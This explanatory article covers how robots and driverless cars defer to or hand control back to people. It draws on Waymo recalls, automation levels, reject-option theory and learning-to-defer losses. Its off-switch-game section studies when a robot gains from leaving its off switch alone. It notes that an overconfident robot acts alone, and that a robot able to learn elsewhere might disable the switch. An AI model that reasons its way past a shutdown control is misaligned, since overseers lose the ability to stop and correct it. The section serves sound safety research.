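# How an embodied agent should hand back control at the edge of its competence

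## What does it mean for a machine to hand back control?

An embodied agent, such as a warehouse robot, humanoid or automated car, is a machine that senses and acts in the physical world or a simulation of it. Every such agent eventually meets a situation it cannot handle, and it may then leave the decision or the action to a person or another system. Engineers call this deferral. If control of the machine itself passes to a person, the transfer is called a handover. Computer scientists work on getting machines to recognise the cases they will get wrong, and human-factors researchers study how people perform when they suddenly have to step in.

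On 18 May 2026, seven driverless cars operated by the robotaxi company Waymo drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for roadworks in the San Francisco Bay Area. On six occasions in April, Waymo cars in Phoenix had driven past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and described these events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The company said the software had failed to recognise the roadworks, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

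### Four responses

A car that comes upon cones it cannot make sense of can carry on, ask for information, transfer control to a person, or stop.

The Waymo cars carried on at speed. A machine can also carry on more cautiously, and the software in the recall now slows the car when it detects that it may be in roadworks. But slowing is not always enough. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross. In that situation the car detects the danger but responds to it inadequately.

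A machine that asks a person for a fact or advice, then acts on the answer, is still in control. For driverless cars, this is usually called remote assistance. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a case in which the person's answer was wrong. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car met a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it then asked a remote agent in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. Up to that reply, the car had done what a designer would want by stopping and asking a person the right question, but deferring helps only if the person is more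 likely to be right than the machine.

Transferring control demands more of the person, who now has to steer and brake, or guide the robot's arm. It also requires someone within reach of the controls. A private car usually has a driver in the seat, but an empty robotaxi doesn't, and a remote agent who answers questions does not steer or brake.

A machine can stop without a person's involvement. In vehicles, the automatic stop is called a minimal risk manoeuvre, and the vehicle performs it when nobody has taken over or something has failed badly. A machine can also combine responses, as the Austin car did when it stopped, asked and then carried on.

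### Three reasons to use them

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into its next action, and is usually a trained neural network. Many robots now run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. General-purpose language models can also control robots by writing and running code. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), a company that ranks robot policies put two such models at the top of its November index, ahead of every policy built specifically for robots.

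With any of these, the instruction itself may be the problem. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl away, and there are two bowls on the counter. The robot may be able to move either bowl, and only needs to know which one the speaker meant. It can find out with a short question, so making the person take over the controls would waste their time.

Asking a question helps a robot much less when it lacks the skill for the task. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) covers ten household and industrial tasks in simulation. In these tests, run in November 2026, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Much therefore depends on whether a robot can recognise failures like the other 39 episodes.

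Ten of those 39 failures were the laundry episodes, and a rule against attempting laundry would have caught them all. Astra succeeded every time on three tasks, including playing a toy piano and adding on an abacus. On the other six tasks it succeeded 31 times out of 60, and for at least some of these a robot would need a more specific warning than the name of the task. A fixed list of what a robot can do would also become outdated quickly, since nine of the ten policies at the top of Playground's index were less than three months old.

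Finally, the situation may be unlike anything in the agent's training, which researchers call distribution shift. The agent's makers then have little evidence about whether it will cope. This case is awkward because the network that misreads the scene is often the same one that has to signal a problem. If a car does not recognise roadworks, for example, nothing about them prompts it to hand back control. Any confidence estimate the policy gives is probably least reliable here.

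Real cases do not always fit neatly into one category. In Austin, the rule was clear and the car could wait, but it lacked one fact about the lights on the bus. The distinction still matters for design, because a single uncertainty score is not enough to decide whether the agent should ask, hand over or stop.

### Why an image classifier has it easier

Computer scientists have long let image classifiers abstain. A program that sorts X-rays can set a doubtful one aside for a doctor. The X-ray stays the same in the meantime, so abstaining only delays the result and takes some of the doctor's time.

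An embodied agent rarely gets such a pause. A car at 65 miles an hour travels nearly 300 metres during a ten-second wait for an answer, perhaps past the place where the answer would have helped. Some actions also can't be undone, such as pouring the wrong liquid into a soup. The doctor in the X-ray example sits down to look at the picture, but the person a robot needs may be reading, asleep, or in another state with only a few camera views. Doing nothing isn't always safe either, because a car that stops in a fast lane becomes a hazard and a two-legged robot that cuts its motors falls over.

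Often the robot does not even detect that it has failed. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compares robots with AI agents that write software. A coding agent runs a test that passes or fails, but a VLA outputs a continuous stream of movements with no built-in signal that the task is done. When the gripper closes, the robot gets no signal showing whether it is holding the cup or has missed it. The robot also sees only part of its surroundings at any moment and has to keep track of the rest.

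How much this matters comes out of a simple model in the same report. Suppose that each step of a task succeeds with probability $p$. After each attempt an evaluator judges the outcome, and its judgement is correct with probability $\alpha$. Whenever it reports a failure the robot tries again, up to $k$ attempts. The chance that the step ends in a real success is then

$$p^* = p\,\alpha\,\frac{1-r^k}{1-r}, \qquad r = p(1-\alpha) + (1-p)\alpha,$$

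where $r$ is the chance that an attempt leads to a retry. Take a task of ten steps with $p = 0.85$ and up to five attempts at each. With no checking at all, the robot completes the whole task about 20% of the time ($0.85^{10}$). With an evaluator that is right 90% of the time, the figure rises to about 82%, although the robot's skill has not changed. If the evaluator is no better than a coin toss, the figure falls to about 14%, because the robot sometimes rejects five attempts in a row, good ones included.

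The model treats each attempt as independent, with the same odds of success. Wang and colleagues consider this conservative because a well-designed system works out why an attempt failed and adjusts the next one. That seems fair for actions that can be repeated, but the assumption is too optimistic for a dropped glass, because the robot can't try again and would have needed to foresee the failure.

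### Who watches, and who is the fallback

Carmakers and regulators have gone further than most of robotics in deciding in advance which person a machine may rely on. They start from the operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. A company can change the limits of this domain without changing the machine's skill. NHTSA recorded that after the flooding fault, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it developed a permanent fix. Such limits only work if someone or something can tell when the vehicle is about to exceed them.

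Within that domain, duties depend on the level of automation. The engineering body SAE International defines six levels, from 0 to 5, and reworded its short descriptions of them in the September 2026 edition of its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*. Only levels 2, 3 and 4 matter for handing back control.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must supervise constantly and step in when needed, without counting on a warning.

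At Level 3 the system does all the driving under defined conditions, and the driver may stop watching the road but must take over after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction. The alert is called a takeover request, the person expected to respond is the fallback user, and the time from the request until the system reaches its limit is the time budget.

At Level 4 the system watches the road and is its own fallback, so if something goes wrong the vehicle is supposed to reach a safe stop without a human driving. People may still be involved. Waymo classes its cars as Level 4, and the agent in Michigan was there to give advice, not to rescue the car.

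UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 systems, draws the main line between Levels 2 and 3. Only systems at Level 3 and above manage every situation that can reasonably be expected within their operational design domain, so only their drivers may disengage.

An SAE level applies to the feature in use rather than to the car, so a driver's duties can change during a single trip. The levels also define roles regardless of what people actually do, so they specify who should be ready to take over but don't establish whether that person will be. For example, a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver.

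### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives reasons to think that the person taking over control will often be unprepared. The paper is mainly about operators in industrial control rooms, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. It starts with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. Operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These are the hardest tasks, and operators no longer do the routine work that used to prepare them.

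The loss takes several forms. Physical skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots back and forth. After years of only watching, an experienced operator can end up performing like an inexperienced one. Yet a takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than average. The operator also lacks knowledge of the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

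She also did not think that telling people to watch closely would help. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Automation can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it until the fault is too large to control, so the person has to take over when the fault is at its worst. She advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously". She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

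This argument rests on experience and older experiments, and it needs adjusting for cars. Most drivers still drive by hand on some days, so their skills should fade less than a plant operator's, but they may have seconds to respond where an operator had minutes. The part about attention has held up well. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, cite evidence that long passive monitoring makes drivers less vigilant and slower to take over, although in their own simulator experiment the type of hazard affected drivers' responses more than a distracting task did. UNECE warns that drivers are likely to trust a better Level 2 system more and supervise it less closely. Cameras can check for eyes on the road and sensors for hands on the wheel, but according to the regulation, monitoring systems cannot yet directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the driving.

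Bainbridge thought that whether a person should take over depends on whether the process can be shut down and how quickly it fails. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she wrote, the machine should do it automatically. An aircraft in the air cannot shut down and has to be stabilised. A person can take charge of a failing process if there are several minutes to think. For failures that unfold within seconds, she saw no alternative to a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advised against building the process.

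## When is handing over better than carrying on or stopping?

Bainbridge's advice on when a machine should shut down and when a person should take over rests on comparing the losses from each choice. C. K. Chow made the simplest comparison of this kind in 1957, for machines that recognise printed characters, and returned to it in 1970. A machine that is unsure of a letter can guess and sometimes be wrong, or reject the letter and leave it to someone else. Chow worked out when rejecting the letter leads to a smaller loss than guessing.

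### Chow's rule

Suppose an error costs $C_e$, a rejection costs $C_r$ and a correct answer costs nothing. If the machine's best guess has probability $p$ of being wrong, guessing costs $pC_e$ on average. Rejecting costs $C_r$ whatever the letter turns out to be. The machine should therefore reject when

$$pC_e > C_r, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

If declining to answer is a fifth as bad as an error, the machine should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that in this case the decision is the same at 88% and at 96%. The machine's estimate of its confidence therefore needs to be accurate only near the threshold. That is still difficult for robots and cars, because their failures are serious and their thresholds may be a risk of only a few per cent. Telling a 2% risk from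 a 4% risk takes hundreds of trials.

The cost of rejecting can also differ from case to case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a cost that varies. A warehouse robot that asks for help in an empty aisle takes a minute of someone's time, but in a busy aisle it also holds up the robots behind it.

An inequality in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) limits how often a machine will ask for help if it asks whenever its risk of error exceeds a threshold. The share of cases in which it asks cannot exceed the error rate it would have if it never asked, divided by the threshold. Suppose an agent would fail in 1% of cases if it never asked, and it asks whenever its risk exceeds 3%. It will ask in at most a third of cases, because each of those cases has a risk above 3% and the average risk across all cases is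 only 1%. If it asks more often than that, its risk estimates are too high.

Estimates that are too low are more dangerous. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the probabilities contain errors. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) explain one source of these errors in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. Most models that learn only to tell classes apart, including standard neural networks, can flag an ambiguous case but don't measure how unusual an input is. Under distribution shift, such a network may report a low $p$, and a machine following Chow's rule will then carry on.

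### A person who can also fail

Chow gave rejection a fixed penalty, so his rule doesn't account for how well the person handles the case. Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, use a more general version for systems that choose among several classifiers. For each case, the best option is the one with the lowest sum of its chance of error and the penalty for using it. An embodied agent can use the same sum to choose between carrying on, handing over and stopping.

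Let a failure cost $F$, whoever causes it. The agent fails with probability $p$ if it carries on, and the person fails with probability $q$ after a handover. A request costs $R$ for the interruption, and a stop costs $S$, which includes the delay and the chance that someone runs into the stopped machine. The expected costs are then

$$\text{carry on: } pF, \qquad \text{hand over: } R + qF, \qquad \text{stop: } S.$$

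In an invented example, the penalty is 100 for a failure, 2 for a request and 4 for a stop. A person fails 1% of the time when ready and 8% of the time when given short notice.

| | Person is ready ($q$ = 1%) | Short notice ($q$ = 8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of handing over | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| Cost of stopping | 4 | 4 |
| Best choice | Carry on up to a 3% risk, then hand over | Carry on up to a 4% risk, then stop |

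The agent's own risk of failure, $p$, determines whether it should carry on, but it doesn't help the agent choose between handing over and stopping, because the expected loss from either option does not depend on $p$. With these numbers, handing over beats stopping only if the person fails less than 2% of the time. An agent that estimates its own risk perfectly can therefore still choose badly if it doesn't know how ready the person is to take over.

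The best choice also depends on where the car is. If stopping in a fast lane carries a penalty of 15, the short-notice handover, with a penalty of 10, becomes the better alternative to carrying on. The car should then carry on until its risk reaches 10%, because both alternatives are bad.

The figure for $q$ has to come from the cases the agent actually hands over, which are likely to be harder than average. A driver who almost never crashes in ordinary traffic may do much worse when the lane markings have disappeared and the car has just sounded an alarm. Simulator experiments can measure $q$ for drivers, and a model can learn it from a record of an expert's past decisions. The formula also applies when the agent asks a remote agent a question, where $q$ is the chance that a wrong answer leads to a failure. In Austin, that chance mattered more than the car's uncertainty about the school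 bus.

### Waiting for a better look

The risk and the person's readiness to take over both change while the agent decides what to do. As the agent approaches a problem, it usually sees more, but the person has less time to prepare.

Suppose a car detects an object on the road that it cannot identify. The object has a 60% chance of being a plastic bag, which poses no risk, and a 40% chance of being debris, which the car fails to handle one time in eight. The car's overall risk of failure is therefore 5%. With the losses given above, the expected loss is 5 for carrying on, 4 for stopping and 3 for handing over to a driver with full notice. The car will be able to identify the object in five seconds, but by then the driver would have only short notice.

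If the object turns out to be a bag, the car carries on with no loss. If it is debris, stopping has a loss of 4, compared with 10 for a late handover and 12.5 for carrying on. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the car should wait. Now suppose the road is about to enter a tunnel where stopping is too dangerous. The best response to debris is then the late handover, which raises the expected loss from waiting to 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the car should hand over at once. In this example, waiting is the better choice only if the car can still stop safely afterwards.

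Liu and colleagues study a related problem, in which a system consults a series of classifiers and decides after each one whether to go on to the next. To make the best decision at each stage, the system must compare the loss from answering now with the expected loss from continuing, which they calculate backwards from the last stage. Their later classifiers are more accurate, but a person who takes over later has had less time to prepare.

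### Plans for a person who doesn't answer

A person may also not respond at all. Researchers ran into this problem with office software while studying adjustable autonomy, in which a machine varies how much it decides for itself. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes assistants that about ten members of a research group used in the second half of 2000. Each assistant acted for one user, and its hardest regular decision was whether that user would reach a meeting on time.

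The first version of the assistant learned from its user when to leave this decision to them, then waited indefinitely for an answer. When none came, colleagues were left sitting in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself, and one assistant then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. The researchers traced such failures to rigid, one-shot transfers, in which the machine either decides alone or hands over the decision and waits. The time limit was also too rigid, because it returned control to an assistant no better able to decide than before.

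Scerri and colleagues replaced these with transfer-of-control strategies, which are plans made in advance for who gets the decision, for how long, and what happens if they don't respond. In their notation, $H(5)A$ means that the human has five minutes and then the agent decides. A plan can also include steps that gain time but have drawbacks, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. To compare plans, their model uses the quality of each party's decisions, the chance of a reply by a given time, the harm from waiting, and the benefits and drawbacks of a delay. The agent should take the decision back if the expected harm from waiting longer comes to exceed the advantage of having the person decide.

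For a small meeting with the user in the office, the model gave a value of 14.8 to deciding alone, 41.9 to asking first and then deciding, and −277 to asking and waiting indefinitely. The researchers also generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, with a penalty for waiting that grew exponentially. In 70% of these, the best plan had more than one transfer-of-control action. When the penalty grew very slowly, the best plan was usually to hand the decision to the most capable party and not take it back. When it grew quickly, the best plan was usually to give that party a brief chance to decide and then take the decision back.

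A car or robot that asks for help and gets no reply after waiting should usually stop rather than take the decision back. It asked because it might not cope, so deciding for itself makes little sense unless the situation has changed. In vehicles, stopping this way is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. Slowing down gives the driver more time to respond, much as postponing the meeting does, since halving the speed doubles the time before the car reaches the obstacle. In one version of the model, a delay was most useful when the chance of a reply was neither very low nor very high. By the same logic, slowing down does little to help a handover to a driver who is asleep, although it makes any crash less severe.

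After the change, the assistants never repeated their early blunders. This evidence applies only partly to vehicles, because the system treated any user's reply as correct. Control of a meeting can also pass back and forth with little disruption, while two quick transfers of steering control could leave the driver unsure who is driving.

### Doubt about what the person wants

All these comparisons assume that the machine knows what counts as a failure. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) drops that assumption. It models a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is $U$, which may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

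A rational person who knows the action's value, $U$, allows it when $U$ is positive and blocks it when $U$ is negative. Waiting for the person's decision is therefore worth the average of $\max(U, 0)$. This is never less than the robot can get by acting or switching itself off, and it is strictly more if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. Suppose the robot is 70% sure that the action is worth +10 and otherwise expects −10. Acting is worth 4 on average, while waiting is worth 7 because the person blocks the action when it is worth −10. The robot thus gains from leaving its off switch alone, without being separately programmed to obey.

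The result weakens if the person makes mistakes. Suppose in the same example the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth $7 - 10e$, which beats acting only if $e$ is below 30%, the robot's own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 99% sure should wait only for a person who is wrong less than 1% of the time. If it is completely sure, it has no reason to wait for anyone who ever makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

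They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\dot{\pi}$ is how much the person's probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's decisions closely follow the action's real value. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random.

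Overconfidence can make this calculation favor acting when waiting would be better. Suppose the robot is 99% sure when it should be 70% sure, and the person errs 5% of the time. It acts alone and achieves 4 on average, where waiting would have achieved 6.5. Too much doubt about what people want also makes a robot of little use to them. In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

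In this deliberately simple model, the robot decides once, asking carries no penalty, and the person is the only source of information about $U$. If the robot could learn about $U$ elsewhere, it might do better to disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and says the original model's assumptions about both are typically unrealistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) is a later extension.

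The off-switch game gives the kitchen robot with two bowls a good reason to ask, because the robot is unsure what the person wants. A car that can't work out where the lane goes among the cones is unsure of its own skill instead, since it already knows that its passenger wants to arrive unharmed. In that case, the game supports a handover only if the passenger can both judge the road and drive it better than the car can.

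### Unknown costs and other people's costs

The best choice in the three-option example depends on the cost of a failure, which nobody knows. The example sets it at 100. If it is more than 200, and the request still costs 2, the stop costs 4 and the ready person fails 1% of the time, stopping is better than handing over even to that person. An engineer who is unsure of the cost of a failure by a factor of two cannot tell from this calculation which option is better.

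Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) note in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that costs are hard to compare when they come in different units, such as injuries and minutes. A designer can partly avoid this problem by fixing the highest acceptable error rate for the cases the machine handles itself and letting it handle as many cases as possible. Or the designer can fix the share of cases the machine must handle and minimise the errors. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, with a threshold on the risk in each case. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow had already solved the problem for a limit on how often the machine may abstain. Such a limit suits an operator who oversees many machines and can answer only a limited number of calls.

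This removes the need to assign a penalty to each request, but someone still has to judge what error rate is acceptable. The proofs also cover only answering and abstaining, so they don't establish whether the agent should hand over or stop.

A harder problem is that people often set costs that others will bear. One early office assistant postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was correctly applying a rule learned from its user, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else. In the off-switch game, the robot serves one person, and harm to others counts only as far as that person cares about it. A robotaxi company that counts only its own costs might put the cost of a stop at 4. If the stopped car costs the drivers behind it another 10, the total is 14, and the best choice in the short-notice example changes from stopping to handing over.

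The obvious correction is to add those costs to $F$ and $S$, though bystanders rarely have a say in the values chosen. Fixed rules can protect bystanders without anyone having to put a number on the harm. Scerri and colleagues let users forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime, and the assistant then looked for the best remaining plan. A car could have a rule against passing a school bus while its own cameras show an extended stop arm. In Austin, such a rule would have overridden the remote agent's "No" if the car had recognised the arm.

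## How is a model trained to leave a decision to a person?

Comparing the agent's risk with the person's requires two probabilities for every case, and engineers can rarely specify either. A program can estimate both from records of cases that people have already decided. In a method called learning to defer, engineers train a model together with a rule for which cases to leave to an expert, taking the expert's errors into account. Most of the theory is about classification, such as naming the object in a photograph, and engineers must adapt it for a machine that moves.

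### The loss and the best rule

Each training example has three parts: an input $x$, such as a photograph, the correct label $y$, and the label $m$ that the expert chose. The program learns a classifier $h$ and a deferral rule $r$ from many such examples. The classifier picks a label, and the deferral rule outputs 0 to keep a case or 1 to pass it to the expert. The expert may have information that is missing from $x$, as a doctor does after examining the patient.

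Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, charge the system for the errors of whoever decides, and allow an extra cost $c$ for asking. If an error costs 1, the deferral loss on one example is

$$L = \mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0] + \big(\mathbb{1}[m\neq y] + c\big)\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The cost can differ between experts. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) gives each expert a known fee, which would suit a robot that can either call a remote operator or wait for a technician to walk over.

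The best rule follows from comparing the two halves of the loss. Let $\eta_k(x)$ be the probability that label $k$ is correct and $\alpha(x)$ the probability that the expert is right. A classifier that answers should name the likeliest label, which leaves an expected loss of $1-\max_k \eta_k(x)$. Deferring has an expected loss of $1-\alpha(x)+c$. The system should therefore defer when

$$\alpha(x) - c > \max_k \eta_k(x).$$

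The rule for deferring to an expert is Chow's rule with the expert's expected loss in place of a fixed penalty, which makes a plain confidence threshold unreliable. Suppose two kinds of case are equally common and asking the expert carries no penalty. On the first kind, the model is right 55% of the time and the expert 50%. On the second, the model is right 80% of the time and the expert 95%. A confidence threshold would hand over the first kind before the second, even though the expert does better than the model only on the second.

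| Policy | Error on first kind | Error on second kind | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never defer | 45% | 20% | 32.5% |
| Always defer | 50% | 5% | 27.5% |
| Defer when confidence is below 70% | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| Best rule | 45% | 5% | 25% |

The threshold does worse than never asking, because it sends the expert exactly the cases the expert handles badly. No other threshold helps, since any threshold that keeps the 55% cases also keeps the 80% cases. If asking carries a penalty of 0.2, the best rule keeps the 80% cases too, because 0.95 − 0.2 is less than 0.80.

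*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives a medical example. A model that detects skin cancer may be poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at this, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

### Training the two parts together

Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer under that name. Their network outputs a prediction and a probability $\pi$ of deferring, and training minimises the average of

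$$(1-\pi)\,\ell_{\text{model}} + \pi\,\ell_{\text{expert}},$$

where each $\ell$ is that party's loss on the case. Training thus lowers $\pi$ wherever the expert does worse than the model.

They tested this on records of about 11,000 criminal defendants, using the model to predict who would reoffend. The "expert" was a second program with extra information, made unreliable by flipping its answers with 30% probability for defendants younger than average. It was then less accurate overall than the model, but the best combinations of the two outperformed either alone. The trained system deferred more often on older defendants, for whom the second program was reliable. A threshold on the model's own score could not have achieved this, because the score contains no information about where the expert is unreliable.

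Researchers can't train a network directly on the deferral loss, because it only counts errors. A tiny change in the network's weights usually changes no decision, so the count doesn't show which way to adjust them. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the deferral loss. Mozannar and Sontag extended the Madras loss to more than two labels and found that the extended loss was not consistent. It also failed on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The classifier's training loss shrank towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, and the system learned never to defer.

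Their own surrogate treats deferral as one more label. The network gives each label $k$ a score $g_k$ and gives deferral a score $g_\perp$. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the loss is

$$-\log q_y - \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log q_\perp, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}}.$$

The first term raises the share of the correct label. The second raises the share of deferral, but only on examples that the expert got right. Once trained, the system picks the option with the highest score.

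To see why this is consistent, average the loss over many examples with the same $x$. The result is $-\sum_k \eta_k \log q_k - \alpha \log q_\perp$, which is smallest when each share is proportional to its weight:

$$q_k = \frac{\eta_k}{1+\alpha}, \qquad q_\perp = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

Because the shares have a common denominator, their order is unchanged and the best option has the largest share. When the model is right 80% of the time and the expert 95%, the share is 0.41 for the label and 0.49 for deferral, so the system defers.

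### Estimating how often the expert is right

Choosing between the model and the expert requires only the order of their scores, but an embodied agent that can also stop needs the expert's actual chance of success, $\alpha$. In principle, this can be calculated from the softmax network's output by rearranging the formula to get $\alpha = q_\perp/(1-q_\perp)$. However, training doesn't keep $q_\perp$ below one half, and above that the estimate exceeds 100%.

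Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, showed that this happens often. They simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on five CIFAR-10 classes and guessed on the other five. The network's estimate of the expert's chance of being right was above 100% for 3,940 of the 10,000 test images.

Their alternative splits the problem into separate yes-or-no questions, one for each label and one for the expert. With $\phi(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, the loss is

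$$\phi(g_y) + \sum_{k\neq y}\phi(-g_k) + \begin{cases}\phi(g_\perp) & \text{if } m=y\\ \phi(-g_\perp) & \text{if } m\neq y.\end{cases}$$

The last term is ordinary logistic regression on whether the expert was right. Its estimate of that probability, $1/(1+e^{-g_\perp})$, always lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the label scores. Verma and Nalisnick proved that this one-vs-all loss is also consistent. Calibration improved too. The average gap between the estimated and actual probability that the expert was right fell to 3.0%, from 7.6% for the softmax version with estimates above 100% capped at 100%.

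An estimate that is typically off by three points is good for sorting photographs but too imprecise for some physical decisions. In the earlier three-option example, handing over was better than stopping only if the person failed less than 2% of the time, which such an estimate can't determine.

### Joint training or a rule added afterwards

A simpler approach is to train the classifier alone, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compare the two models' confidence. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this also leads to the best rule. Mozannar and Sontag explain how it can fail without those conditions. Suppose the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the classifier can only draw a straight line between classes. If the classifier is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and may fit neither. Joint training can instead fit it to the smaller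 group and leave the larger one to the expert.

In 200 simulated data sets of this kind, joint training gained 6.4 percentage points on average (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1). That gain came from a modified loss that ignores the correct label wherever the expert is right, and the consistency proof does not cover this version. With the standard loss, joint training only matched the simpler approach. Joint training did help on photographs when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images, the joint system reached about 70% accuracy and the separate one 62%.

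A robot's deferral rule may have to be added to a fixed model, because a company that has paid to train a large VLA will not retrain it for each new operator. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, calls this the two-stage scenario and proves consistency for losses designed for it. Two-stage training may sacrifice little. In a comparison on pictures of clothing, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, found that one-stage and two-stage training of separate networks differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Letting the classifier and the deferral rule share one network added less than half a point.

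A drawback of joint training is that a model specialising in the cases its expert finds hard gets less practice on the rest. This matters more for robots than for models that work with photographs, because if the connection to the operator drops, the robot has to stop or fall back on skills it never properly learned.

The straight-line example also shows a limit of consistency. The proofs assume a model that can represent any function, and real models can't. Researchers have therefore defined a second property, realizable $\mathcal{H}$-consistency, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of models the engineer is willing to use. A surrogate loss has this property if minimising it finds a model that makes no errors when combined with its experts, whenever the set contains one. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) report that neither the softmax nor the one-vs-all loss has it. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and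 Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gave losses with both properties for a single expert. Mao and colleagues extended the result to several experts, for model sets in which multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant gives another model in the set. Many neural networks meet this condition, but the premise that some model makes no errors is harder to meet on a public road.

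### Several experts

With several experts, the best rule compares the model's highest label probability with the highest probability that any one expert is right. The softmax surrogate can be extended by adding a score for each expert, but the shares must still add up to 1, so a larger share for one expert leaves less for the labels and the other experts.

Montreuil and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 classifier a pool of simulated experts whose knowledge largely overlapped. As the pool grew from 8 to 32, the accuracy of the softmax system fell from 81.5% to 71.2%. The classifier alone reached about 91%, so the system would have done better without any experts. Their remedy keeps an ordinary softmax for the labels and gives each expert a separate yes-or-no estimate. With this change, accuracy stayed at about 92% for every pool size.

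They also prove a bound for this loss. For any distribution of cases,

$$\text{excess deferral loss} \le \max\left\{\sqrt{2},\sqrt{\frac{2J}{\lambda}}\right\}\sqrt{\text{excess surrogate loss}},$$

where "excess" means the amount above the lowest possible value, $J$ is the number of experts and $\lambda$ is the weight that training gives to the expert estimates. With one expert and $\lambda=1$, an excess surrogate loss of 0.005 still allows an error rate 10 percentage points above the best. The theorem guarantees that better training eventually leads to better decisions. It doesn't give an error rate that an engineer could put in a safety case.

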